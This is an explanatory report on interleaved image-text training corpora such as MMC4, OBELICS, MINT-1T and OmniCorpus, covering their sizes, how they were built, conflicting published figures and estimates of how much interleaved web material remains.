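# Size and growth of interleaved image-text web corpora for multimodal training

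## What an interleaved corpus is and how large the known ones are

An interleaved image-text corpus is a collection of documents, mostly web pages, in which images appear among the text. Developers use these corpora to train multimodal models, which process images as well as text. They usually measure the size of training data in text tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The first large open interleaved corpus, MMC4, was released in April 2023 with 43 billion text tokens. OBELICS followed in June 2023 with 115 billion. MINT-1T and OmniCorpus, both released in June 2024, each have more than one trillion.

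These totals exclude the images. They also measure the size of finished corpora, not the stock of usable pages on the web. A new corpus can be ten times larger than the last one simply because its builders processed more of an existing archive.

Most of these corpora are built from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages released in periodic snapshots, also called dumps. The same page can appear in several snapshots. Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Language Is Not All You Need*, started from 2 billion Common Crawl pages to train Microsoft's KOSMOS-1 model. Khan, Faraz and colleagues (2026), in *Chitrakshara*, put the whole archive at about 50 billion pages, some 46% of them in English and around 1% in Indian languages. Common Crawl keeps each page's HTML, the markup a browser uses to lay out the page. A corpus builder can use the HTML to find where each image stood, then download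 the image if the link still works.

### One page, stored two ways

The older format for training data is the image-text pair, which matches one image with one short text, usually the alt-text that describes the picture on a web page. *OBELICS* (2023), the paper that introduced the corpus of that name, shows the same web page as image-text pairs and as an interleaved document. The page previews a football match between Tottenham and Chelsea. The pairs keep only the pictures and their alt-texts, such as "Tottenham vs Chelsea Live Streaming". The interleaved document also keeps the article, including the kick-off time, the stadium and the record of 54 earlier meetings, with the pictures in their original places between the paragraphs.

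Image-text pairs are plentiful but contain little text. LAION-5B, a large open collection of them, has 5.85 billion pairs according to the survey *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026). Khan and colleagues list it at 135 billion text tokens, which works out to about 23 per image. OBELICS, an interleaved corpus, has about 326 per image. Khan and colleagues also built both kinds of dataset from one crawl of Indian-language pages, which allows a closer comparison. The pairs had 17 text tokens per image, and the interleaved documents had 155.

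One advantage of the pair format over interleaved documents is that it specifies which text belongs to which image. *Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the ambiguity in interleaved documents with a page about a dog and a cat. The sentence about the cat follows the picture of the dog if each sentence is above its picture, but follows the picture of the cat if each sentence is below. A model cannot determine the layout from the order alone. Alayrac and colleagues had no general way to settle this, so during training they linked text to the previous image half of the time and to the next image the other half.

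Alayrac and colleagues accepted this ambiguity because they wanted Flamingo, a DeepMind model, to do well in few-shot evaluations, where the input contains a few pictures with their answers, followed by a new picture that the model must answer for. Such an input mixes text and images, so it resembles a web page more than a single caption. When they trained a small version of Flamingo without web pages, its overall score on five benchmarks fell from 70.7 to 53.4. This is one experiment on a corpus that outsiders could not inspect, but the MMC4 and OBELICS papers both cite Flamingo as a reason for building an open equivalent.

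An interleaved corpus requires running text and a position in that text for each image. The text doesn't have to come from web pages, and some sources supply image positions more readily than others.

- **PDF files.** A PDF fixes where things sit on a sheet, but its reading order often needs reconstruction. *MINT-1T* (2024) describes how: software finds the blocks of text on a page, groups them into columns, reads from the top left to the bottom right, and anchors each image by its distance from the text blocks around it. The result is an interleaved document whose order is partly a guess.
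- **Papers on arXiv, the preprint server.** These come with their LaTeX source, the markup from which the author typeset the paper. The source has a figure command at a definite point in the text, so the place is explicit, even where the printed figure lands on another page.
- **Videos.** A video becomes an interleaved document if someone cuts it into frames and sets each frame at the matching point of the transcript. A clip with a single sentence of description is still a pair, and so is a lone frame with a caption. Flamingo's 27 million short video clips, each with a sentence of description, were pairs in this sense. LAION's *Open Research Dataset*, a large video collection, likewise treats frames from scene changes as a source of image-text data, which does not by itself make it an interleaved corpus.

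MMC4 fits the definition awkwardly. It consists entirely of web pages, and every image has a place in running text, but the images are not where the pages' authors put them. Zhu, Hessel and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal C4*, took their text from C4, an older text-only corpus that had already lost parts of each page. They therefore ignored the original layout and assigned images to sentences using a model's estimate of how well the two matched. In a hand check of 200 documents, they judged 80% of the images well aligned with their sentences.

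### The known corpora

The table lists the main interleaved corpora with published sizes, using their creators' figures where available. M stands for million, B for billion and T for trillion.

| Corpus | Date | Documents | Images | Text tokens | Drawn from | Open | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CM3 | Jan 2022 | 61M | 25M unique | 223B, not text only | Common Crawl news pages, English Wikipedia | No | Aghajanyan and colleagues |
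| M3W (Flamingo) | Apr 2022 | 43M | 185M | – | Web pages | No | Alayrac and colleagues |
| KOSMOS-1 | Feb 2023 | 71M | at most 355M | – | Common Crawl | No | Huang and colleagues |
| MMC4 | Apr 2023 | 101.2M | 571M | 43B | Common Crawl, one snapshot | Yes | Zhu and colleagues |
| OBELICS | June 2023 | 141M | 353M | 115B | Common Crawl, 25 snapshots | Yes | *OBELICS* |
| MM1 | Mar 2024 | 500M | 1B | 500B | Web pages | No | McKinzie and colleagues |
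| MINT-1T | June 2024 | 1,054M | 3.42B | 1.02T | Common Crawl pages and PDFs, arXiv | Yes | *MINT-1T* |
| OmniCorpus | June 2024 | 2.2B | 8.6B | 1.696T | Common Crawl, Chinese websites, YouTube | Yes | *OmniCorpus* |
| Chitrakshara | Mar 2026 | 50M | 193M | 30B | Common Crawl, 95 snapshots | Yes | Khan and colleagues |

Two rows, KOSMOS-1 and M3W, have no token total. The image count for KOSMOS-1 is also only an upper bound, based on a limit of five images per page. Flamingo was trained on a random stretch of 256 text tokens from each M3W page, so one pass over all 43 million pages supplied at most 11 billion text tokens, which may be far fewer than the full corpus contains.

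MMC4 also exists in several sizes, and a model described as "trained on MMC4" may have used any of them. The version with fewer faces, which Zhu and colleagues made for privacy reasons, has 77.7 million documents and 33 billion tokens. A strictly filtered "core" version has 7.3 million documents and 2.4 billion tokens.

OmniCorpus still appears to be the largest open corpus. Khan and colleagues list nothing larger in their March 2026 survey, and no larger open release since mid-2024 has turned up, though one with only a download page and no paper would be easy to miss. The addition closest to it in size in their survey is mOSCAR, which has 315 million documents, 1.2 billion images and 214 billion tokens across 163 languages. Chitrakshara is much smaller than the largest corpora because it covers only 11 Indian languages, which are scarce in Common Crawl. Some other recent sets are small by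 design, such as *IntReal* (2026), which has 100,000 selected sequences.

Companies have also kept building their own interleaved corpora, so the largest open corpus may not be the largest in use. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes an interleaved corpus built from recent Chinese and English websites and from books, and the *MiMo-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes another built from web pages, books and academic papers.

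### Where the published figures disagree

Several of the numbers above differ from one paper to the next, mostly because later papers copied them into comparison tables.

Published counts differ least for MMC4. *OBELICS* lists it at 103 million documents and 585 million images, while Zhu and colleagues' own MMC4 paper gives 101.2 million and 571 million. The higher counts probably come from an earlier release. Both papers give 43 billion tokens, so the choice of source hardly affects any comparison.

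The sources differ more widely on the size of the dataset for MM1, a family of models from Apple. The comparison table in *MINT-1T* lists 400 billion tokens, but McKinzie, Gan and colleagues (2024) state in the appendix of *MM1* that they built a dataset of 500 million documents, 1 billion images and 500 billion text tokens. Their figure should stand, since it describes their own dataset. *MM1* also mentions 600 million interleaved documents, but that number covers the whole interleaved part of the training mixture, which includes OBELICS.

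The CM3 row has the most conflicting figures. *MINT-1T* and Khan and colleagues both list 10.7 million documents and 373 million images. Aghajanyan, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *CM3*, report 61 million documents and 25 million unique images, which Zhu and colleagues repeat correctly. The larger image count might include repeats of the same image, but that would not explain the much lower document count. All four papers give 223 billion tokens, but that total is not comparable with the others because CM3 keeps part of the HTML markup and writes each image into the document as 256 tokens. If each of the 25 million images occurred once, the images would account for 6.4 billion tokens, about 3% of the total. Repeated images would raise the share.

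Khan and colleagues give two document counts for Chitrakshara, 50 million and 53 million. Their counts for individual languages add up to 50.5 million, which supports the lower total.

The published version of *OmniCorpus* (2025) keeps the totals of 8.6 billion images and 1,696 billion text tokens, and the survey *Unified Multimodal Understanding and Generation Models* (2025) repeats them alongside a count of 2.2 billion documents. But the token total for the Chinese part of the corpus is inconsistent with the average tokens per document stated for that part. Either one figure is wrong or the two count different things, and this remains unresolved. The overall total of 1,696 billion tokens therefore may not be accurate to four digits, and comparisons based on MINT-1T are safer.

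### Growth depends on the unit

MINT-1T has about 24 times as many text tokens as MMC4, 10 times as many documents and 6 times as many images. All three factors describe the same 14 months. The choice of starting point matters as well:

| Comparison | Months apart | Text tokens | Documents | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMC4 to OBELICS | 2 | 2.7× | 1.4× | 0.6× |
| OBELICS to MINT-1T | 12 | 8.9× | 7.5× | 9.7× |
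| MMC4 to MINT-1T | 14 | 24× | 10× | 6× |
| MMC4 to OmniCorpus | 14 | 39× | 22× | 15× |

MMC4 has an unusually high ratio of images to text. It has 571 million images to OBELICS's 353 million, but well under half the text. A document in MMC4 averages 5.6 images and about 425 text tokens, while one in OBELICS averages 2.5 images and about 816 tokens. Part of the difference is that MMC4 sets no limit on images per page and contains more duplicate images. Growth measured from MMC4 therefore looks fast for text and slow for images. If growth is measured from OBELICS, two months later, images grew slightly faster than text. The "10x" in MINT-1T's subtitle compares it with OBELICS, and is more accurate for text tokens and images than for documents.

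Documents and tokens vary as units of size. A document can be a short news item or a 50-page PDF, the upper limit in MINT-1T. Token counts depend on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into pieces, and a tokenizer made for English will often split Hindi or Chinese into more pieces than English text of the same length. The mix of sources also differs between corpora. About 922 billion of MINT-1T's tokens come from web pages, 93 billion from PDFs and 9 billion from arXiv. Counting only web pages, MINT-1T has about 21 times as many tokens as MMC4.

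The largest uncertainty concerns the images. A multimodal model turns each image into a number of visual tokens, which it processes alongside the text tokens. A total that covers both is:

total tokens = text tokens + (visual tokens per image × number of images)

The number of visual tokens per image depends on the model rather than the corpus. Alayrac and colleagues used 64 in Flamingo, the experiments in *MINT-1T* used 128, McKinzie and colleagues settled on 144 for MM1, and CM3 used 256. At 128 per image, MINT-1T's 3.42 billion images come to 438 billion visual tokens, or 30% of a combined 1.46 trillion text and visual tokens. At 22 per image they would come to 75 billion, and at 1,024 to 3.5 trillion, more than three times the number of text tokens.

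The next table applies the same rates to three of the open corpora.

| Visual tokens per image | MMC4 | OBELICS | MINT-1T | Growth, MMC4 to MINT-1T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (text only) | 43B | 115B | 1.02T | 24× |
| 22 | 56B | 123B | 1.10T | 20× |
| 128 | 116B | 160B | 1.46T | 13× |
| 1,024 | 628B | 476B | 4.52T | 7× |

As the number of visual tokens per image rises, the growth factor approaches 6, the factor for images alone. This number can also change how the corpora rank by size. OBELICS is larger than MMC4 only below about 330 visual tokens per image.

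## How the corpora were built and why they grew

Building each of the large interleaved corpora involved roughly the same steps: collecting web pages, discarding pages with poor text, downloading the images, discarding unsuitable images and removing duplicates. The corpora differ in how much of Common Crawl was processed and how much of that was discarded, and these two choices account for most of the growth since 2023.

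Most of the starting material disappears along the way. Zhu and colleagues give intermediate counts for MMC4, and *OBELICS* gives them for its own corpus:

| Step | MMC4 documents | MMC4 images | OBELICS documents | OBELICS images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 365M | – | 41.2B | – |
| After language, quality and early duplicate filters | Already applied | – | 1.1B | 3.6B links |
| After downloading | 115M | 1.37B | – | about 2B |
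| After image and text filters | 101.2M | 571M | 365M | 1.4B |
| After final removal of repeats | – | – | 141M | 353M |

The starting counts for MMC4 and OBELICS are not comparable. MMC4 started from 365 million documents that had already passed several filters, while OBELICS started from 41.2 billion that included pages in every language and many duplicates.

### Selecting the pages

Zhu and colleagues started from C4, which comes from a single Common Crawl snapshot from April 2019. C4's filters kept only pages that a language detector rated as English with at least 99% confidence. They also removed repeated three-sentence passages and dropped every page containing a word from a list of obscenities. This left 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens.

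Zhu and colleagues then returned to the archived pages to find image links, but they kept C4's text unchanged. MMC4 therefore has about 28% of both C4's documents and its tokens. Because its text came from C4, MMC4 could not have exceeded 156 billion tokens even if every page had supplied a working image.

The builders of OBELICS went back to the raw archive and processed 25 snapshots, from February 2020 to early 2023. After they extracted the main text of each page and dropped pages with very unnatural text, they had 41.2 billion documents. A language classifier removed 63.6% of these as non-English, which leaves about 15 billion. Three more filters reduced the 15 billion to 1.1 billion:

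- a comparison of texts that finds near-duplicates
- a limit on repetition within a page
- a classifier that had learned to tell Wikipedia and similar text from ordinary Common Crawl pages.

Only about 7% of the English documents remained after filtering. *OBELICS* does not give a separate count for each filter, so it is unclear how many of the 14 billion removed documents were poor pages and how many were duplicates of good ones.

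The MINT-1T team used the OBELICS method for extracting pages but filtered the text less strictly. They accepted a page as English at 65% confidence, where OBELICS required 80%, and used simple rules against repetition and obvious junk instead of models that score text quality. One reason to prefer this approach, according to *MINT-1T*, is that OBELICS leans heavily towards the humanities and social sciences, possibly because its filters favoured pages that resemble Wikipedia. The OBELICS team had also found that stricter cut-offs reduced the number of documents without improving their quality.

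OmniCorpus has the longest time range of the four. Its Common Crawl part covers snapshots from 2013 to the end of 2023, according to *OmniCorpus CC 210M*, the download page for some of that material. The *OmniCorpus* paper reports that early steps removed 47% of the documents and then 80%. If the 80% applies to the documents left after the first step, about 11% of the original documents remained at that point.

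### Downloading the images

Many image links in Common Crawl stop working before anyone tries to download the images. Zhu and colleagues downloaded the MMC4 images in the second half of 2022, more than three years after the crawl. Only 115 million of the 365 million documents, or 32%, had at least one image they could still download. This figure doesn't measure how many links had failed, because many of the other 250 million documents may never have had a suitable image.

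*OBELICS* provides a more direct measure. Its builders tried 3.6 billion links over a few days, using 20 virtual machines, and obtained an image from 55% of them. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) explains that an image's owner may have taken it down or put a different image at the same address. A replacement is harder to detect because the download succeeds, so the 55% may include some pictures that the page's author never chose.

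Builders usually publish links instead of images. The full MINT-1T collection takes up more than 300 terabytes, which its creators considered too much to host. Anyone who wants to train on such a corpus must download the images themselves and will get less than the published total. *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports that by June 2024 only 70.5 million of the 141 million OBELICS documents were still complete. In DataComp-Medium, 99.6 million of 128 million image-text pairs (78%) were still available.

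The gap between 50% and 78% could arise even if links in OBELICS worked about as often, because an image-text pair needs only one working link, while a complete interleaved document needs all of its links to work. OBELICS averages 2.5 images per document. If 76% of links worked and failures were independent, about half of the documents with that many images would be complete (0.76^2.5 ≈ 0.50). This estimate is rough because the number of images varies and links on the same page often fail together.

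The rule for handling documents with missing images considerably affects the size of a corpus. The 70.5 million figure comes from a team that discarded any document with a missing image. The MINT-1T team discarded a document only if none of its image links worked, which keeps more text but leaves gaps where some images were.

An image that downloads successfully may still be unusable. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) describes a crawl that had retrieved 76.1% of its DataComp links by April 2026. Only 39.6% of the links led to a usable image, mainly because the team rejected images with a shorter side under 256 pixels. The limit for MMC4 and OBELICS was 150 pixels, so more of the same downloads would have passed. Both corpora also excluded images with one side more than twice as long as the other, because many of these are advertising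 banners. In MMC4, a filter for sexual content then removed about 10% of the remaining images.

### Placing the images in the text

OBELICS first removed headers, menus, tables and other parts of each page's HTML that rarely contain continuous text, which made the files more than ten times smaller. It then read each image's position from the HTML and kept the remaining paragraphs and images in their original order. MINT-1T used the same approach for web pages.

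Zhu and colleagues could not do this for MMC4, because C4 had lost parts of the pages. They used CLIP, a model that converts images and text into vectors, with similar vectors for a picture and a sentence that match. For each page, they calculated the similarity between every image and every sentence. They discarded an image if its similarity to every sentence was below 0.15. They then looked for the arrangement with the highest total:

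total similarity = sum of s(i, j) over all pairs in which image i goes with sentence j

Each image goes with one sentence, and each sentence can take at most one image. Mathematicians call this a linear assignment problem.

Suppose image A scores 0.30 with the first sentence and 0.28 with the second, while image B scores 0.29 and 0.16. Both images match the first sentence best, but linear assignment pairs A with the second and B with the first, because this gives a total of 0.57, against 0.46 for the reverse pairing. If a page has more images than sentences, the leftover images go to the sentences they match best.

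Limiting each sentence to one image spreads the images across more of the text. Zhu and colleagues compared this limit with assigning every image to its best-matching sentence. The limit raised the average share of sentences with an image from 22% to 34%, while average similarity fell only slightly, from 0.245 to 0.240.

### Removing repeats

Duplicates can inflate every published count without adding anything new. OBELICS deduplicated across all 25 snapshots, removing near-identical texts before downloading any images. After the download, it kept only the most recent document for each web address and for each exact set of images. The second rule catches news articles copied by several sites. OBELICS also removed images that appeared more than ten times in the corpus, and paragraphs that appeared at least three times on the same site, such as "Share on Facebook". The paragraph rule alone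 removed about 15% of the text.

During this final stage, OBELICS shrank from 365 million documents to 141 million and from 1.4 billion images to 353 million. The pornography filter removed only about 1% of documents, and the filter for images whose creators had opted out of AI training removed only about 0.047% of images. Repeated documents and images must therefore account for nearly all of the reduction, even though the builders had already checked the texts for duplicates once.

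Zhu and colleagues removed repeated images within each MMC4 document but did much less across documents. They discarded an image if it had more than ten duplicates in a sample of 60,000. An image would need over 200,000 copies among the 1.37 billion downloads to appear that often in the sample, so this rule would remove only extremely common icons and advertisements.

This probably explains much of the difference that *OBELICS* found in the share of unique images, which was 84.3% for OBELICS and 60.6% for the version of MMC4 with fewer faces. OBELICS has 298 million unique images, compared with roughly 230 million in that version of MMC4. The full MMC4 corpus could still have more unique images than OBELICS. If 60.6% of its 571 million images were unique, it would have about 346 million.

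Repeats can survive more easily in MINT-1T because its builders compared documents only within each snapshot. They used a Bloom filter, a compact record of text already seen, to find repeated paragraphs, and discarded any document in which more than 80% of the paragraphs were repeats. A page that appears in ten snapshots could therefore enter the corpus ten times. The limit of ten copies per image also applied to each snapshot separately. The datasheet in *MINT-1T* lists no redundancies, but the paper describes no check across snapshots that would support this.

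Working on one snapshot at a time makes it easier to divide the job among machines. Building MINT-1T took about 4.2 million CPU hours, or about 75 days of continuous work on the average of 2,350 processor cores the team had available.

Other builders have compared material across snapshots on a smaller scale. *WAON* (2025) describes 155 million Japanese image-text pairs from six snapshots. Its builders removed repeated links, repeated captions and near-identical images across all six. They removed repeated text before downloading the images, which avoids requesting the same picture many times. The OmniCorpus team also removed duplicate documents before downloading images, which cut image requests from 30 billion to 9.65 billion.

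### Why the corpora grew

Much of the motivation came from text-only training. *OBELICS* notes that the developers of LLaMA, a language model Meta trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, thought an even larger dataset would have helped. A year later, the MINT-1T team still described open interleaved corpora as smaller and less varied than text-only ones. They wanted to close that gap and the one between open data and the private data of leading AI companies.

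Later corpora drew on more snapshots. MMC4 used one and OBELICS used 25, while MINT-1T covers every snapshot from October 2018 to April 2024 in full, plus parts of earlier ones back to May 2017. Size did not rise in proportion to the number of snapshots. OBELICS has only 1.4 times as many documents as MMC4, or about 5.6 million per snapshot compared with MMC4's 101 million, because overlap between snapshots and stricter filtering offset most of the gain from using 25.

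**Looser filters.** MINT-1T has 7.3 times as many web documents as OBELICS but only roughly twice as many snapshots, so it must have kept three to four times as many documents per snapshot. The snapshot estimate assumes the same rate as in the OBELICS period, about eight a year. This gives MINT-1T about 45 full snapshots, or about 57 if all the partial ones are counted as full.

Weaker text filters and weaker removal of repeats both contributed to MINT-1T's growth, and the published counts do not separate their effects. OBELICS had 2.6 times as many documents before its final stage, which removed repeats, as it had afterward. Skipping such a stage could therefore produce much of the same increase, and some of MINT-1T's apparent growth may be repeated material.

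**New file types.** *MINT-1T* adds 24 million PDFs and 870,000 arXiv papers to just over a billion web pages. The PDFs make up 2% of the documents but 9% of the text, because they average about 3,900 tokens each, compared with about 900 for a web page. Together, the PDFs and papers contain 102 billion tokens, nearly as many as OBELICS. The PDFs came only from snapshots between February 2023 and April 2024, so earlier snapshots may contain many more. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* describes how Alibaba's developers added books to the model's training data, using a smaller vision-language model to extract the text and match it to the figures and photographs.

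**Other languages.** OBELICS kept only English documents, which removed about 26 billion of the 41.2 billion that had passed a first check on text quality. The OmniCorpus team added Chinese websites, and Khan and colleagues collected pages in Indian languages. The gain depends heavily on the language. Khan and colleagues searched 95 snapshots but found only about a third as many documents as OBELICS has from 25.

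OmniCorpus also includes interleaved documents made from YouTube videos. These come from outside Common Crawl, so the number of its snapshots does not limit how much material they can add.

### Older pages or new ones

Most of the increase from OBELICS to MINT-1T appears to come from pages that Common Crawl had already saved when OBELICS came out. The snapshots for OBELICS end in early 2023 and those for MINT-1T in April 2024, so only about 14 months of web snapshots were new. The following estimate assumes that every month from October 2018 supplied the same amount of web text to MINT-1T:

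| Source of the text in MINT-1T | Text tokens | Increase over OBELICS | Share of increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages, snapshots up to February 2023 | about 730B | about 615B | 68% |
| Web pages, later snapshots | about 190B | about 190B | 21% |
| PDFs and arXiv papers | 102B | 102B | 11% |

The assumption that each month contributes equally could be wrong in either direction. The partial snapshots from 2017 and 2018 would raise the share of older material. Image links are more likely to work on recent pages, which would raise the share of newer material. But even if the later snapshots supplied twice as much text as the table suggests, the older ones would remain the largest source of the increase.

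The 21% also doesn't measure new writing on the web, because Common Crawl revisits many pages and a 2024 snapshot contains articles that are years old. The PDFs and arXiv papers were new to interleaved corpora, but many could have existed well before 2023.

The Common Crawl part of OmniCorpus depends even more on older snapshots. Its snapshots start seven years before those of OBELICS and end less than a year after them. They also cover most of the same period as MINT-1T, so the two corpora probably share many pages, and adding their token totals would count those pages twice. Later builders have few older snapshots left to add, so to get another increase of this size from Common Crawl, they would have to keep more of each snapshot, including more file types and languages, or wait for new snapshots.

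## How much interleaved material remains on the web

How much interleaved corpora can still grow depends on which images their builders draw from. Thousands of times more images exist than builders have so far found on usable pages in Common Crawl. The number of images on public web pages with useful text lies between these two figures, but no one has measured it directly.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, estimated in August 2024 that close to 10 trillion images exist. The estimate is based on the number of photographs people take, around 1 trillion a year, so it includes pictures they never uploaded from their phones.

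Public web pages contain far fewer images than Epoch AI's figure of 10 trillion. In a June 2024 revision of *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues estimated that Google's index has about 250 billion pages. The Common Crawl documents in *OmniCorpus* average 3.3 images each. If every page in Google's index had that many usable images, the total would be about 825 billion, or 8% of 10 trillion. The real number must be much lower, since most pages fail the filters for text quality.

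Common Crawl covers only part of the web. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that it contains 75 billion unique addresses. The OmniCorpus team obtained 988 million English documents from it, with about 3.3 billion images. The archive may contain more usable material than the team kept.

### The argument that Common Crawl is running out

According to *OmniCorpus*, the availability of Common Crawl images is "nearing exhaustion", which was one reason for adding Chinese websites and videos. The paper gives no measurement alongside this claim, but the sizes of the two largest open corpora offer some support:

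1. Two teams built MINT-1T and the Common Crawl part of OmniCorpus separately, using different filters and different ranges of snapshots.
2. Both ended up with about one billion web documents (1.03 billion and 988 million).
3. If Common Crawl had many more usable documents, at least one team would probably have found them.
4. Builders have therefore already collected most of what Common Crawl can supply.

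The third premise is the weakest, because neither team tried to collect everything. Both took only English documents from Common Crawl. The PDFs in *MINT-1T* contain 93 billion tokens and came from only about 14 months of snapshots. If earlier snapshots back to October 2018 supplied PDFs at the same monthly rate, the total would exceed 400 billion tokens. That estimate is probably too high, because the same PDF can appear in many snapshots and older links are more likely to have failed.

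The similar totals may also be a coincidence, because MINT-1T's billion documents may include many copies of the same page.

The amount of usable material also depends on the filters. The 988 million documents in OmniCorpus represent about 1.3% of Common Crawl's addresses, or 3% of the English ones if English makes up 45% of the archive. Keeping 4% of the English addresses instead of 3% would add about 360 million documents. OmniCorpus also has smaller subsets of the same documents, selected by stricter standards, that range from 600 million down to 2.5 million.

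With filters like these, builders may have collected most of the usable English web pages in Common Crawl. This is weak evidence about how much material remains in other languages, in other file types or outside the archive. *OmniCorpus* collected 1,196 million documents from Chinese websites alone, more than it collected from Common Crawl.

### The argument that images are plentiful

Epoch AI's August 2024 analysis asked how large AI training runs could become by 2030. Its case for abundant visual data has three premises:

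1. There are about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. The video figure rests on an estimate of 14 billion YouTube videos with an average length of 615 seconds.
2. Each image or second of video is worth about 22 text tokens.
3. Developers can use this material to train models.

The first two premises give 440 trillion tokens of images and video, which Epoch AI rounds to 400 trillion. In the same analysis, Epoch AI estimates that the indexed web has about 500 trillion tokens of text, so images and video would nearly double the supply.

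The value of 22 tokens is very uncertain. Epoch AI gives a range of 2 to 290, which would put the total between 40 trillion and 5,800 trillion.

A larger problem for interleaved corpora is that most of these images probably have little text around them. Villalobos and colleagues counted pictures shared on Instagram, Snapchat, WhatsApp and Facebook for their 2022 estimate, many of them in private messages. Public posts are often short too. The 2024 revision estimates that the average Instagram post has 8 to 16 tokens, while the Common Crawl documents in OmniCorpus average 757. A photograph with such a short caption is closer to an image-text pair than to an interleaved document.

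### Why two estimates led to opposite conclusions

Two months before Epoch AI's August analysis, Villalobos and colleagues estimated a much higher total for images and video. They still judged that total too small to change their forecast of a data bottleneck, although they expected developers to find ways around it.

| | June 2024 | August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Text tokens per image or second of video | about 30 | 22 |
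| Images | 300T | about 220T |
| Video | 1,350T | about 220T |
| Total | 1,650T | about 440T |

Most of the difference comes from video. YouTube accounts for about 7% of internet traffic, and both analyses use this figure to judge how much video exists in total. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that YouTube also has 7% of all video, which makes the total about 14 times larger than YouTube alone. Epoch AI took the 7% as a sign that YouTube is already so large that the total is unlikely to be much greater.

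The June figure for video also doesn't match its stated assumptions. People upload about 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, which is 0.95 trillion seconds a year. At 30 tokens per second, ten years of uploads would come to 284 trillion tokens. Dividing that by 7% gives about 4,050 trillion, three times the published figure.

The conclusions differ because the two analyses address different questions. Villalobos and colleagues asked when training datasets would use up the stock. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, finds that datasets for language models have grown by a factor of 2.7 each year. At that rate, adding 1,650 trillion tokens to a text stock of 500 trillion delays exhaustion by only about a year and a half.

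The August analysis estimated how much computing power developers could use. Developers usually enlarge a model along with its dataset, so the computing power needed rises with roughly the square of the dataset's size. Epoch AI concluded that images and video would allow training runs ten times larger than text alone. A tenfold increase would require roughly three times as much data, with images and video each contributing as much as text. But the central estimates of 220 trillion tokens each for images and video would allow runs only about 3.5 times larger.

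### Forecasts of when images will run out

In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues projected when the stock of images would be exhausted. Their median date was 2046 when they extended the past growth of image datasets, and 2038 when they extended the growth of computing power. Together, the 90% ranges ran from 2032 to 2062. In a summary of the paper, Epoch said its estimates of the image stock were best treated as lower bounds because it had spent less time on them.

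These dates are now mainly of historical interest. The same paper gave 2024 as the median date for exhausting high-quality text. The 2024 revision, which covered all public human text, gave a range of 2026 to 2032.

By 2025, Epoch AI expected that human-written text might run out before 2030 but training data as a whole would not. It suggested that images, video and audio could increase the public stock tenfold or more. If images and video supplied all of that increase, each image or second of video in the August 2024 count would have to be worth about 225 text tokens, near the top of the earlier range. At a growth rate of 2.7 times a year, a tenfold increase would last a little over two years. The extra data would help only if training on it improved models enough to justify the cost, which Epoch AI considered uncertain.

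### A rough estimate for interleaved documents

None of these forecasts counts interleaved documents. A rough illustration can start from the text that the OmniCorpus team found in Common Crawl and scale it up to the indexed web and to all languages:

748 billion tokens × (250 billion ÷ 75 billion pages) ÷ 0.45 ≈ 5.5 trillion tokens

The 0.45 is the English share of Common Crawl. The result is a little over three times the size of OmniCorpus. Scaling up the number of images in the same way gives about 24 billion, or roughly 1/400 of Epoch AI's figure of 10 trillion.

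The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Estimated stock |
|---|---|
| Original values | 5.5T |
| Google's index has 100 billion pages | 2.2T |
| Google's index has 1,200 billion pages | 27T |
| Common Crawl has 50 billion pages | 8.3T |
| 36% of pages are in English | 6.9T |
| 20% of pages are in English | 12.5T |

The estimate of the interleaved stock depends most on the size of Google's index. Villalobos and colleagues give a 95% range of 100 billion to 1,200 billion pages for the index. They took 100 words, measured the share of pages containing each word in a large web sample, and checked how many results Google reported for it. If a word appears on 1% of the sampled pages and Google reports 2.5 billion results, the index should have about 250 billion pages. Google's ordinary search page reports about half as many results as the programming interface they used.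 Using those lower counts would reduce the estimate of the interleaved stock to about 2.8 trillion tokens.

The figures in the ratio of 250 billion to 75 billion are also not directly comparable, because Common Crawl's addresses have accumulated over years and include pages that no longer exist, while Google's index describes the web at one time. The estimate also assumes that pages outside Common Crawl are as likely to be usable as those inside it. Google leaves out some pages it considers poor, so its index could contain a higher share of usable documents, but there is no direct evidence either way.

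The English share is also uncertain. The 36% figure comes from the language filter used for OBELICS, and the 20% figure from an observatory of online languages that Villalobos and colleagues cite. Dividing by the English share, whichever figure is used, assumes that pages in other languages supply as much usable text as English pages.

Indian languages provide a partial check on the estimate. They make up around 1% of Common Crawl, which should yield about 16 billion tokens at the English rate. Khan and colleagues found 30 billion for Chitrakshara. Some of the excess probably comes from tokenizers splitting Indian languages into more pieces, but the result gives no sign that the estimate is too high for these languages.

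Effective stock also accounts for repeated training on the same material. For ordinary web text, Epoch AI assumed that low quality reduces the stock to a fifth and that models can train on the remainder five times, so the two adjustments cancel out. The estimate of 5.5 trillion tokens is already for filtered text, so only the repetition would apply. Five passes would supply about 28 trillion training tokens if later passes were as useful as the first.

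Some uses need much stricter filtering. *IntReal* collected samples for teaching models to generate text and images together, and discarded a whole sequence if one segment was defective. It kept only about 10% of the samples. Keeping the same share of the 5.5 trillion tokens would leave about 550 billion.

### New pages, lost links and blocked crawlers

The stock grows much more slowly than corpora have grown. In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues estimated annual growth at about 7% for text and 8% for images, assuming that output per internet user stays constant and growth depends on the number of users. At 7%, a stock of 5.5 trillion tokens would gain about 390 billion in a year, more than three times the size of OBELICS, but would take ten years to double. Open corpora grew 24-fold in the 14 months from MMC4 to MINT-1T. If the largest open corpus resumed growing by a factor of 2.7 a year,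 it would pass 5.5 trillion tokens in about 14 months.

Even 7% growth may be too high an estimate for pages that remain online. Villalobos and colleagues note that Google's index did not grow steadily over the previous decade. One possible reason is that 2% to 16% of web links break each year, which could offset much of the new material. Google may also be limiting the size of its index.

Broken links affect interleaved documents more than plain text, because builders still have to download the images. If 2% of links broke each year, 90% would still work after five years, compared with 42% if 16% broke each year.

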